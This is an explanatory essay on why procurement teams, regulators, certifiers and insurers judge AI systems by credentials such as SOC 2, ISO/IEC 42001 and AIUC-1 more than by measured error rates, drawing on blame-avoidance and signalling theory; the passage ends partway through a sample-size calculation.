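# Why buyers, regulators and certifiers approve AI on credentials rather than measured performance

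## What gatekeepers check: credentials and measurements

An AI system usually needs approval before anyone buys, sells or uses it. Gatekeepers are the people or bodies who give that approval. For example, a hospital's purchasing team picks a program that drafts doctors' notes, a bank's security staff decide whether a chatbot may access customer records, and a government agency decides whether a company may sell software that reads X-rays.

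Gatekeepers can judge an AI system by its credentials, such as certificates, brand names and signed declarations, or by measuring how often it makes mistakes on realistic cases. Critics of AI procurement and regulation often complain that gatekeepers rely mostly on credentials and seldom take measurements. If the critics are right, this needs explaining, because whether a system works would seem to be the first thing to find out. Anyone designing a safety certificate for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, faces the same choice between credentials and measurements.

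### Who can refuse, and what they answer for

Buyers can decline to purchase a product. They answer for its price and, less directly, for whether it helps its users, who are often other people. A purchasing officer, for example, does not read the clinical notes that AI software writes. Buyers are further removed from users when a public agency chooses for many of them at once, as in Ontario's procurement of AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from the conversation with the patient.

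The buying organisation's compliance office consists of lawyers, security specialists and privacy staff. It rarely chooses a product, but it can block or delay one that the buyer wants. It is responsible for data breaches, broken laws and failed audits, so a secure but mediocre tool causes it little trouble. Its questions therefore tend to be more about the seller than the tool's output, and they often come as a form. Writing as an auditor in *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, Pierce (2026) says that most companies selling software as an online service are asked for a SOC 2 report during the sales process, and describes security questionnaires that end with a request for one.

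A regulator can keep a product off the market and is accountable to legislators and courts for the products it allows. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration clears many medical devices through the 510(k) process, which requires a device to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. In the European Union, a conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. The maker carries it out for some products, but for others the law requires a notified body, an outside organisation that an EU state has designated for the task.

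A certifier has less power than a regulator because it can only withhold its own certificate, and the refusal hurts only if buyers ask for that certificate or a law requires it. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) quotes the trade's definition of certification as "third-party attestation related to products, processes, systems or persons", so a certificate can cover an organisation's procedures without covering its product. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes many of the best-known standards but leaves certification to separate bodies. National accreditation bodies can check these certifiers, but according to ISO's *How to become a certification body*, each certifier decides for itself whether to seek that check.

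### Credentials, measurements and the line between them

A credential is a sign of quality that a gatekeeper can check without running the system, such as a certificate, a brand, a regulatory clearance or a signed declaration. Domain labels like "clinical" or "legal" AI, which claim that a product is built for a field, are also credentials. Credentials appeal to gatekeepers largely because they are legible, meaning easy for a non-expert outsider to read, compare and defend afterwards. "ISO 27001 certified: yes" fits in one spreadsheet cell, reads the same way for every bidder and will still make sense to an investigator three years later. An error rate of 4% is hard to interpret or compare until someone explains which mistakes counted as errors, on whose cases, and in whose judgement.

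Measured performance means results from running the system on relevant cases and scoring what it does. Relevant cases are ones like those the system will meet in use. A scribe that does well on clean studio recordings may do badly in a noisy clinic where patient and doctor speak with different accents. The test also needs enough cases. If a system handles 300 independent cases without an error, the tester can be roughly 95% confident that its real error rate is below 1%, because a system that failed 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing all 300. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes some 3,000 error-free cases, and if the task is medical or legal, a qualified person has to read every output.

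In a blinded evaluation, judges score outputs without knowing which product made them. A hospital might, for example, record fifty consultations with the patients' consent, run the recordings through three competing AI scribes, remove the product names from the notes, shuffle the notes and have clinicians mark omissions and invented details. Without blinding, clinicians who expect the famous product to be better may forgive errors that they would count against an unknown one, so the test would partly measure brand reputation.

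Whether a piece of evidence works as a credential depends on what the gatekeeper does with it. A seller's benchmark score comes from running the system, but a buyer who copies it from a brochure without seeing the test cases is taking it on trust, much as with a certificate. Conversely, a credential such as a clearance can rest on a careful clinical study. A gatekeeper's reliance on a credential therefore does not show that nobody measured the system's performance.

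### A ladder of evidence

The kinds of evidence that sellers offer and gatekeepers accept can be roughly ranked, from weakest to strongest, by how directly they show whether an AI system does its job well.

| Rung | What somebody examines | What stays unexamined |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation: the seller's own signed statement that it meets a requirement | Nothing, at the time of signing; the force comes from penalties for a false statement | Everything the statement asserts |
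| Management-system certificate | How the organisation runs its processes, as an outside certifier finds them | The quality of the product's output |
| Outside audit of controls | Whether specific safeguards exist and, in the stronger form, worked over a period | Whether the product's answers are right |
| Seller's own test | The system's output on cases that the seller chose and scored | Whether the cases were fair, and whether the seller left out bad results |
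| Independent blinded test | The output of competing systems on the same cases, with product names hidden | How people use the system in practice, and what its errors lead to |
| Trial of real outcomes | What happens to patients, clients or staff with the system and without it | Other settings, later versions of the software, rare harms |

The ranking would change with the question. A compliance officer who wants to know whether a supplier will leak patient records learns more from an audit of controls than from a trial showing that doctors finish their notes sooner. Even for quality, the middle of the ranking is debatable. An outside audit is independent but doesn't examine the output. The seller's test ranks higher here because it does, though it comes from the party with the most to gain. A reader with a low enough opinion of sellers could reasonably swap the two.

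Stronger checks also require the developer's cooperation. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, a feature on accountants as evaluators of AI, reports that developers rarely let outsiders check whether their proprietary software is reliable, secure and free of harmful bias. A hospital can still score the notes that an AI scribe produces during a trial subscription, but it will have a harder time learning what data the developer used for training or whether the underlying model has changed since the test.

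### What SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 cover

Three credentials come up often in technology sales. Two of them, ISO 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001, are management-system standards, which set rules for how an organisation runs its processes and do not grade the product's output.

ISO/IEC 27001 is an information security standard. Conformity means that an organisation has a system to manage risks to the security of its data (ISO, 2022). The IEC, the electrotechnical standards body that co-publishes the standard, intends the requirements for organisations of any type, size or nature (IEC, 2022). An organisation that claims conformity must meet every core clause, but it assesses and treats its security risks according to its own needs, so two certified companies can have quite different safeguards.

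ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same approach to AI. *AI management standard*, a summary from the Estonian standards body EVS, lists leadership commitments, planning, AI risk assessment, monitoring, audits and corrective action among the standard's contents, and ISO adds data protection and the assessment of AI's impacts. According to ISO (2023), the standard offers a way to manage AI risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* likewise states that the assessment covers the management system. A company that follows the standard may well test its models, but the certificate attests to its process and includes no performance score. ISO nonetheless advertises greater trust in AI applications as one of the standard's benefits, which a hurried buyer could easily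 take as a claim about the product.

The standards bodies know about this confusion and have rules to prevent it. In older guidance on two other management-system standards, ISO 9001 for quality and ISO 14001 for the environment, ISO warned that certificates "are not product certifications or product guarantees" and barred companies from showing the marks on products or packaging. The certification company DNV has a similar rule for its clients in *Use of certification marks*, which forbids any use of a management-system mark that could suggest a certified product or service.

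The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the professional body of US accountants, writes the criteria for SOC 2. An independent accounting firm examines a service company against them and issues a report, not a certificate, as arc42's *SOC 2* points out. The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, though according to Pierce only security is required. Cloud Security Alliance's *What is SOC 2* explains that a Type 1 report covers the design of the company's controls, while a Type 2 report also covers how they operated over a period. It adds that most customers require Type 2.

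The U.S. Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a table based on the AICPA's standards, lists the parts of a Type 2 report: a description of the system, management's written assertion that the controls worked, and the auditor's opinion, together with the tests performed and their results. Management's assertion is a self-attestation, but the outside auditor checks it.

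However, the company largely sets the standard it is audited against. The auditor asks whether the controls gave reasonable assurance that the company met its service commitments and system requirements, and AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) also tie controls to "achieving the entity's objectives". If a seller of AI software has never committed to a level of accuracy, the auditor has no such commitment to test. The company may also "carve out" a subcontractor, leaving that firm's services out of the company's description of its system. A product that runs on another company's language model could therefore have a clean report even though the auditor did not examine the model's supplier.

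Processing integrity is the part of SOC 2 closest to accuracy, since it concerns whether a system processes data completely and correctly. Even there, the auditor gives an opinion on controls and does not grade a sample of the AI's answers. Sensiba's *AI Accuracy* states that SOC reports were not designed to validate AI accuracy. Sensiba, an accounting firm, sells a different report for that purpose and so has a reason to stress the gap, but its claim is consistent with the AICPA's *System and Organization Controls*, which presents SOC reports as information for managing the risks of outsourcing.

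SOC 2 reports are also harder to interpret than their popularity suggests. The AICPA's rules restrict them to readers who know enough about the system, its risks and its controls to understand them. Checking whether a seller has a report takes no such knowledge, and a questionnaire can record the answer with a tick.

*AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) describes a draft revision that adds AI-related points for auditors to consider. They cover model monitoring, prompt manipulation (inputs written to make a model misbehave), data poisoning (tampering with the data that a model learns from) and the disclosure of AI-generated output. If approved, the new criteria will apply to examinations that start on or after 31 December 2027. Auditors would look at a wider range of controls, but the examination would still be an audit of controls.

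Some newer certificates do involve running the system. AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is a standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. When KPMG (2026) announced that one of its AI products had earned the certificate, it reported more than 900 technical tests, including tests for hallucinations, the false statements that language models make with apparent confidence. The audit firm Schellman, a partner in the scheme, contrasts this testing with ISO 42001's focus on risk management. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported in October that the two organisations had since developed a certification for AI systems and agents, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027. These schemes combine credentials with measurement, but a buyer who sees only the badge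 or the number of tests does not learn how often the product failed.

### Three explanations and a disputed premise

Gatekeepers might accept credentials instead of measured performance for three reasons. Credentials may protect the person who approves a system, who can point to a recognised certificate if it later fails. They may also be a reasonable substitute for testing, because good tests are expensive and a seller able to earn the credential is more likely to have a sound product. Finally, sellers may cause the reliance on credentials by influencing which ones exist and which ones buyers learn to ask for.

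All three assume that credentials outweigh measured performance, which is open to dispute. Some gatekeepers demand test results or clinical trials and reject products that do poorly. A survey of the paperwork will also tend to understate how much testing goes on, because certificates, tender documents and clearances leave public traces, whereas a hospital that tries out three AI scribes and drops two may publish nothing.

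## The view that credentials protect the person who approves

Someone who approves an AI system gets little credit when it works and has to answer for it when it fails. A board, auditor, journalist or court can rarely rerun the decision, so they ask whether the approver acted reasonably. An approver can answer quickly by pointing to an easily understood credential, whereas one who relied on a trial must defend the trial's design as well as the choice of product. On this view, gatekeepers prefer credentials because they expect to be questioned in this way. The view doesn't imply that gatekeepers are lazy or dishonest, since it is sensible to prepare for such questions.

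### Legitimacy, copying and blame

Much of the theory comes from *Institutionalized Organizations*, by the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977). They proposed that organisations adopt departments, rules and procedures largely because society regards them as proper. Adopting them brings legitimacy, which brings money, support and a better chance of survival, whether or not they improve the work. Earlier theorists had held that organisations build these structures to coordinate the work, but researchers kept finding that people broke the rules and left decisions unimplemented.

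Meyer and Rowan write that using accepted techniques "displays responsibility and avoids claims of negligence". They give the example of managers who commission econometric analyses that perhaps nobody reads, understands or believes. If the plan fails, the managers can still show investors that they acted prudently. The argument applies almost unchanged to software purchasing, with a SOC 2 report in place of the econometric analysis.

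Meyer and Rowan also explain why such organisations might avoid measurement. Their formal structure comes to differ from their daily work, and people rely on mutual confidence and good faith instead of inspection. A hospital with an AI committee and a certified vendor already looks responsible. Testing the AI would add little to that appearance, and a bad result would leave a record that somebody has to explain.

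Meyer and Rowan say their theory applies less where customers can easily judge a product, because a market often develops there and efficiency often decides who succeeds. Buyers and governments can inspect a car, but they can't as easily discredit a high-school graduate. AI systems fall at different points between the two. A clinician can check a scribe's note against the recording in minutes, whereas lawyers may continue to disagree about the quality of a long legal memo. If the theory is right, credentials should matter less for scribes than for legal research tools. Meyer and Rowan illustrate their propositions with examples but do not measure how often organisations behave this way.

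In *The iron cage revisited* (2000, first published in 1983), DiMaggio and Powell explain why organisations end up with the same structures. Some pressure is coercive, as when a large customer refuses to buy without a particular report. Some is normative and comes from professions, whose members learn the same practices and carry them from employer to employer. The rest is mimetic, meaning that organisations copy others when they are unsure what to do. DiMaggio and Powell expect more copying where goals are ambiguous and where people understand a technology poorly, and both are often true of a company buying its first AI agent. Copying also protects the person who approves the purchase, because it is hard to call a choice reckless when every comparable firm made it.

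Audits feed the same habit, according to the accounting scholar Power (1999). *The Audit Society* argues that organisations increasingly formalise their activities so that auditors can check them, and that audits impose values of their own, often with harmful side effects. In AI purchasing, an auditor can readily confirm who has access to a chatbot's logs but would struggle to confirm that its advice is good, so the logs may get the attention. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) addresses critics who said that Power had relied too much on Britain, had not explained what mechanism keeps audit growing, and had "sampled on the dependent variable", which means picking cases where the effect had already occurred. The last complaint applies to the whole blame-protection view, because stories about empty certificates are easy to find but don't show how common such certificates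 are.

In *The Blame Game*, Hood describes how government officials try to avoid blame by managing how events look, arranging organisations so that responsibility falls elsewhere, and following standard routines. Credentials help with the last two, because an outside certifier takes on part of the responsibility and a fixed checklist replaces a personal judgement that somebody could later criticise. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish between avoiding blame in anticipation of trouble and in reaction to it. Officials collect credentials in anticipation, but those who have already approved a product, as one US official had with Microsoft's government cloud GCC High, also have a reason to defend the credential afterwards.

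### A model of expected blame

An official can prefer a well-known vendor even when they know that another vendor's product is better, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the well-known vendor's system has a 6% chance of failing badly enough to cause an inquiry, while an unknown vendor's system, which did better in tests, has a 4% chance. If the well-known vendor's system fails, people treat it as bad luck, and the official gets 10 units of blame. If the unknown vendor's system fails, people ask why anybody chose it, and the official gets 50. The expected blame is 0.6 units for the well-known vendor and 2 units for the unknown one, so an official who wants to avoid blame would choose the system that is more likely to fail.

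Expected blame is the chance of failure multiplied by the cost of blame:

- known vendor: 0.06 × 10 = 0.6
- unknown vendor: 0.04 × 50 = 2.0

An official who minimises expected blame picks the known vendor, even though its system fails 50% more often than the unknown vendor's. A failure by the unknown vendor brings the official five times as much blame, so the official would choose that vendor only if its failure rate fell below 0.6 ÷ 50, or 1.2%, a fifth of the known vendor's rate.

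The official in this example cares only about blame, but most officials also care about harm to users. Suppose that harm causes the official *h* units of distress per failure. The expected total of blame and distress is then 0.06 × (10 + *h*) for the known vendor and 0.04 × (50 + *h*) for the unknown one, and the two are equal when *h* is 70. The official would therefore choose the better product only if the harm distressed them more than seven times as much as the blame for a failure by the known vendor, and even quite conscientious people could fall short of that.

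In the model, a certificate can also lead the official to switch to the unknown vendor, even if it does not make the product any better. The official switches if the certificate cuts the blame for a failure from 50 to anything below 15, because 0.04 × 15 is 0.6. A blinded test would work just as well if the people who later judge the official accepted it as a defence. Test results can therefore influence officials in the model, but only to the extent that the results reduce blame or the officials care about users for their own sake.

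The model makes two simplifications that favour the known vendor. It leaves out any reward for picking a newcomer that does very well, and it assumes the protection a brand gives the approver is permanent, though repeated public failures would weaken it.

### What experiments on accountability found

Psychologists who study accountability in the laboratory distinguish process accountability, where people must justify how they reached a decision, from outcome accountability, where they answer only for how it turned out. An official who must show that the paperwork was in order is under process accountability.

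Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed a large research literature in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and concluded that accountability can reduce bias, increase it or have no effect, depending on its form. It is most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will answer to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and reasoning and whose views they do not know. Approvers are often in a different position because they know beforehand that the auditor will look for the certificate.

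Most early experiments favoured process accountability. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, list studies in which it made people less likely to keep investing in a failing course of action, better at estimating how likely their judgements were to be right, and more thorough in searching for information. But Patil and colleagues doubt that these results apply to real organisations. In most of the experiments, participants did not know what the evaluators regarded as a good procedure, so they had to think hard about what they could defend. Employees usually do know, and the researchers warn that they may just conform, even to defective practices.

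An experiment with working professionals supports the warning. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) had account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies take part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most objectively accurate information. Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to showing the behaviour that the blame view describes, though the staff were judging advertisements, not buying software.

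The effect of process accountability also depends on the type of task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people estimated values from several clues, much as a buyer estimates the price of a used car from its age and mileage. Process accountability improved judgement when each clue added its own share to the answer, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on the others. Choosing an AI tool can be this harder kind of task, since an AI scribe's suitability may depend on how the clinic's noise, accents and specialty combine.

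The largest test ran from August 2014 to June 2015 in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* reports on 1,850 participants who could put probabilities on 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Everyone in the main experiment received the same 90 minutes of training before the researchers randomly assigned them to process, outcome or hybrid accountability. The researchers scored the outcome group on accuracy alone. Half of the process group's score came from signs of diligence that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as how often people updated their forecasts and how many sources they linked to. The other half came from their written justifications, each scored by about eleven trained raters. The hybrid group's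 score gave equal weight to process and accuracy.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened. Zero is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always answers 50-50 on a two-option question scores 0.5. Each group's averaged forecasts scored 0.28 under outcome accountability, 0.30 under the hybrid and 0.33 under process accountability. The gap between process and outcome was modest but grew over the months. A group with no accountability scored 0.41, but its members had no training and were not randomly assigned.

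In the tournament, participants held accountable for their process wrote explanations that helped other forecasters more. An organisation that wants to learn from its decisions has a reason to value such explanations, even if it loses some accuracy.

The tournament suggests that people judged on signs of quality do somewhat worse over time than people judged on results, even when the signs are good. But the forecasters got frequent feedback, while a purchasing officer may wait years to learn whether a choice was right. None of these experiments asked officials to choose between a credential and a test result with their own jobs at stake, so the central step in the blame view rests mostly on theory and analogy.

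### What vendors' indemnities cover

Contracts can protect approvers too. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's legal losses, and it works as a credential because a buyer's lawyers can check for one without running the system. According to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*, Microsoft, Adobe, Shutterstock, OpenAI, IBM, Google and Anthropic had offered intellectual-property protection for AI output by the end of 2023, though generally not to users of free versions.

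These promises remain narrow. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated in November, cover business customers against claims that its models' output infringes someone's intellectual property. There are six exceptions, including cases where customers should have known that the output infringed, ignored safety features, or combined the output with other companies' products. The company gives no indemnity for beta services, holds users responsible for what its agents do on their behalf, and tells hospitals that use ChatGPT for Healthcare to always verify the information it provides.

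Anthropic makes a similar promise in its *Commercial Terms of Service*, covering claims about its training data but not patented inventions that appear in an output. It does not warrant that outputs are accurate, and it makes the customer responsible for evaluating them. Outside the indemnity, it excludes lost profits and caps its liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If a customer paid $60,000 in that period and then had to pay its own clients $2 million because the model gave them wrong figures, it could recover at most $60,000. It would first have to show a breach, since Anthropic never promised correct figures. Large customers may negotiate better terms.

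Buyers thus get the most protection against copyright claims and very little against wrong answers. Copyright and patent claims made up about 23% of AI-related lawsuits in a study by the insurance broker Gallagher, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), so the indemnities were not meant to cover most of this litigation. Sellers can fairly argue that they do not control how customers use a general-purpose model, and that they would have to charge more if they insured every answer.

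An organisation that bears the losses from errors has a good reason to test before it buys. But an employee decides whether to run the test, and the blame view depends on this separation between who bears the losses and who decides. A lawyer who secured an indemnity has done what colleagues expected, even if the indemnity would not cover the most likely kind of failure.

### Insurance: exclusions, new policies and the certificates behind them

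Until recently, general liability, professional and cyber insurance often covered AI losses because nothing in the policies excluded them. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes this as "silent AI". In January 2026 Verisk's Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. (It is unrelated to the ISO that publishes ISO 27001.) The broadest exclusion, CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel, whenever the harm arises out of generative AI. Another removes only the personal and advertising injury cover, and the third applies to cover for products and completed work.

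Insurers worry about errors that repeat. In Lyons's example, a badly calibrated vision system on a production line passes a whole defective run before anybody notices, and that one mistake produces thousands of identical claims. Insurers also have few past losses to base a price on.

The insurer Berkley wrote a wider exclusion for policies that protect directors and officers, cover professional errors or insure the managers of benefit plans. It applies to the use or development of AI and, as Insurance Journal reports, to the customer's own policies and procedures for AI. A management-system certificate such as ISO/IEC 42001 attests to those procedures, so a company with this exclusion could hold the certificate and still have no cover for a claim about how it governs AI.

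Nobody seems to know how many policies contain these exclusions. In July, a lawyer told Insurance Journal that she expected rapid adoption, though market pressure might hold some insurers back, and a Verisk executive who had helped write the forms could not say how many insurers were using them. By September most insurers' wording still did not mention AI, according to a think-tank report covered in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). The law firm Fenwick finds that insurers address AI more often by excluding it than by expressly promising to pay, though Jones Day (2026), also a law firm, points out that cyber, directors' or technology policies may still cover some AI losses. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's view that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding it, and that most companies have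 not bought AI-specific cover. Kenneally's company sells evidence to insurers, so she has an interest in raising the alarm. Hinton also reports that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. If that is even roughly right, an insurer can learn little about AI losses from a security certificate.

Some newer insurance policies depend on AIUC-1, the certificate for AI agents that involves technical tests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which is behind the standard, combines it with audits and insurance. Under the plan Fortune (2025) described, auditors try to make AI agents fail, invent facts or leak data, and companies with safer systems pay less for cover. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs announced the first policy backed by an AIUC-1 certificate. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the process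 involved more than 5,000 adversarial simulations.

The sales pitch fits the blame view closely. The newsletter Why You Should Join, which is favourable to the company, describes a hypothetical customer-support product stuck in a pilot because the buyer's security team wants results from attack tests and its lawyers want an indemnity. The seller hands over a certificate and a policy, and both objections go away. The pilot does not settle the matter, even though the buyer is already running the product. The standard does have some substance, however, because it requires an independent party to evaluate hallucinated outputs at least every three months.

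In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, security executive Lenny Zeltser identifies weaknesses in the scheme. The seller chooses its auditor and which agent to certify, while one company writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with credit-rating agencies taking payment from the firms they rated, which contributed to inflated ratings before 2008. The company's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hit their own insurance business. But *AIUC-1 Explained*, an article by the security vendor Mindgard, reports that the company earns commission, part of it contingent, on a partner insurer's policies. Contingent commission usually depends on how profitable the policies are, so bad agents would cost the company some money, but less than they would cost an insurer that carried the whole risk.

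Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that raised $10 million in October, plans to monitor every AI agent that a customer runs instead of relying mainly on a periodic certificate. It also wants to block harmful actions before they happen and put its own money behind the remaining risk, as Insurance Business reports in *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). If the plan works, Harbor will see failures as they occur and pay for some of them, so it will have a stronger reason than an auditor to find out how well a system works.

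### Why defensible reasons can be good reasons

Defenders of process make the serious argument that it spares people from answering for luck. Patil and colleagues report this as a standard argument for process accountability. In the blame model, the unknown vendor's system still fails 4% of the time, so a superior who judges only by results will punish one in twenty-five officials who made the better choice and praise most of those who made the worse one. Similarly, patients sometimes die after correct treatment, and a hospital that punished every death would drive doctors away from the sickest patients.

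Public purchasing must also be fair. A losing bidder is entitled to ask why it lost, and "our staff preferred the other one" invites suspicion of favouritism or bribery. A published list of requirements treats bidders alike and lets a court check the decision. Hood accepts that blame can be useful because it helps to establish who is responsible. Power (2019) similarly argues in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* that auditing does not inherently subvert an organisation's values and may even strengthen them. Credentials may also carry real information about quality, as signalling theory in economics holds.

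These points justify having a defensible procedure, but they don't settle what it should contain. A purchasing rule could require a blinded evaluation on fifty local cases, with scoring criteria that every bidder sees in advance. That would be fair to bidders and easy to defend, and it would protect an official whose choice later turned out badly. The blame view is therefore less relevant to whether organisations should follow procedures than to why so few procedures would include such a test.

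The view can also be tested. Suppose a trusted body published free, reliable test results for every product on a shortlist. Approvers who had used credentials only to save the cost of testing should switch to the results at once. Those who had used credentials for protection should keep asking for certificates until auditors, courts and superiors began to ask for the test results instead.

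## The view that credentials are a reasonable substitute for testing

Approvers who don't fear blame might still prefer certificates to test results. Good tests are expensive, and a certificate can be informative if better sellers can get one more easily. This argument comes mostly from economists, who have studied for more than fifty years how people trade when one side knows more than the other.

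### Markets where only sellers know the quality

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, asked what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. In his main example, owners of used cars know whether they have a bad car, or lemon, but buyers can't tell, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who keep them. The cars on sale then get worse on average, and buyers offer less.

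This process can destroy a market. In Akerlof's model, quality runs evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at exactly its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times as much, so every car ought to change hands. At a price of 1, however, only owners of cars of quality below 1 will sell. The average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so buyers won't pay 1. A lower price doesn't help, because more owners withdraw their cars. At any price, the average car on offer is worth at most three-quarters of that price to buyers, so nobody trades.

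A company that sells AI scribes could face the same difficulty. If hospitals can't see that its notes contain fewer errors, it can't charge for the extra work behind them, and a worse product will undercut it. Akerlof lists guarantees, brand names and licences among the institutions that counteract the problem. A guarantee shifts the risk to the seller, and a brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by buying less from the company in future. Gatekeepers who consider such credentials therefore give sellers a reason to maintain quality. Akerlof adds that the certifier must be credible. When employers can't rely on a school's grades, for example, even its most capable pupils suffer.

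Retaliation works only if buyers notice that they got a bad product. The owner of a used car usually finds out, but some goods remain hard to judge even after use. These are called credence goods, a term from Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). One of their examples was removing an appendix, which makes sense only if the organ is diseased. Chiu and Karni (2020) explain in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* that the problem arises because the same expert diagnoses the problem and sells the solution. Customers can tell whether the treatment worked but not whether they needed it, so suppliers persistently tend to prescribe too much. Chiu and Karni cite a finding that in the Swiss canton of Ticino, the general population had about a third more operations than doctors and their relatives.

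Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, name software, car repairs and medical treatment as leading examples of credence goods. They note that other economists apply the term to goods whose quality is hard to judge even after purchase, such as organic food. Much AI output fits this broader use. A client whose lawyer relied on an AI memo that missed a helpful precedent may lose the case without ever learning why.

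Dulleck and colleagues ran an experiment with 936 people to find out what makes such markets work. Each buyer needed either a cheap or an expensive version of a product, and only the seller learned which. The researchers varied whether sellers had to supply a version good enough for the buyer's need (liability), whether they could charge only for the version they supplied (verifiability), whether buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and whether buyers could choose among several sellers. Liability made a large difference, and verifiability made very little, although in theory either should have made the market efficient. Reputation also had little influence. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability it did not make the market more efficient, because sellers often supplied the cheap version to buyers who needed the expensive one.

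These results weaken the case for treating a brand as a substitute for testing. Liability worked best, but AI companies' standard contracts mostly exclude it for wrong answers. However, buyers in the experiment could not learn how a seller had treated anybody else. Hospitals and law firms talk to each other, so reputations are probably more informative in real markets than in the laboratory.

### When a certificate separates careful sellers from careless ones

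In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) studied employers who can't see how productive applicants are but can see their education. He pointed out that education separates applicants only if the more productive ones need less money, time or effort to get it. Otherwise everyone faces the same choice and gets the same amount of education.

In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. Reaching education level *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a required level and 1 to everybody else. Meeting the requirement then raises a worker's pay by 1, which is less than it costs the less productive workers if the required level is above 1, and more than it costs the more productive workers if the level is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers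 perfectly.

In a job market where education does not make anyone more productive, employers can still learn a great deal about applicants from it. This is the best answer to the complaint that an ISO certificate or a SOC 2 report doesn't grade a product's output. If companies that build accurate products also keep good records, they will pass an audit cheaply. Buyers could then use the certificate to find accurate products, even though the auditor never examined one.

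The condition for a certificate is the same as for education. Suppose, with invented figures, that a certificate lets a seller earn 100 more on a contract. It costs a careful firm 40, because the firm already has the policies, logs and incident records that the auditor wants. It costs a careless firm 150, because the firm has to create them. The careful firm gains 60 by getting certified and the careless one would lose 50, so only careful firms do it. In general, the certificate separates the two when

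cost to the careful firm < premium < cost to the careless firm.

Now suppose that automation cuts the careless firm's cost to 20 by producing documents that look right. The careless firm then gains 80 from the certificate, more than the careful firm does. Every firm buys one, so buyers learn nothing from it. If the allegations against the compliance start-up Delve are right, some certificates have already become this cheap. But software that only gathers genuine records would save the careful firm money and leave the careless one with the same gaps to fill.

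A certificate can also stop working because buyers rely on it more. If the premium rises from 100 to 200, the careless firm gains 50 by getting certified, even if certification still costs it 150. So when large customers start to insist on a certificate, the certifier has to make it harder for careless firms to get.

Most certificates probably only partly separate careful sellers from careless ones. Suppose half of all sellers are careful. If 90% of careful sellers and 30% of careless ones hold the certificate, a certified seller has a 75% chance of being careful (0.45 ÷ 0.60), and an uncertified one has a 12.5% chance. If 85% of careless sellers held it, a certified seller's chance of being careful would drop to 51%, barely above the 50% for a seller picked at random.

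Spence also noted that a characteristic may be a signal for some jobs and not for others. A company can be strict about passwords and sloppy about transcription, so buyers may learn a lot about its security from a certificate but nothing about the quality of its transcripts.

Signals can leave everyone worse off. If a quarter of Spence's workers are less productive, an employer who ignored education would pay every worker the average productivity, 1.75. With an education requirement just above 1, the productive workers end up with about 1.5 after paying for their education, and the others get 1. Nothing in the model lowers the requirement to the minimum that separates the two groups. Buyers of AI could similarly ask for more and more certificates without learning any more about the sellers.

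Finally, signals in Spence's model stay accurate because employers learn how productive workers are after hiring them and adjust their beliefs. Buyers of credence goods get much less of this feedback, so they may go on trusting a certificate for years after it stops separating good sellers from bad.

### What measuring performance costs

Suppose a hospital wants to know which of two AI scribes is better, and that 95% of one product's notes and 93% of the other's are acceptable. The number of cases it needs depends on how much error it will tolerate. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of finding a real one (the power). With those conventions, the hospital needs this many cases for each product:

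7.85 × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.93 × 0.07) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 2,200

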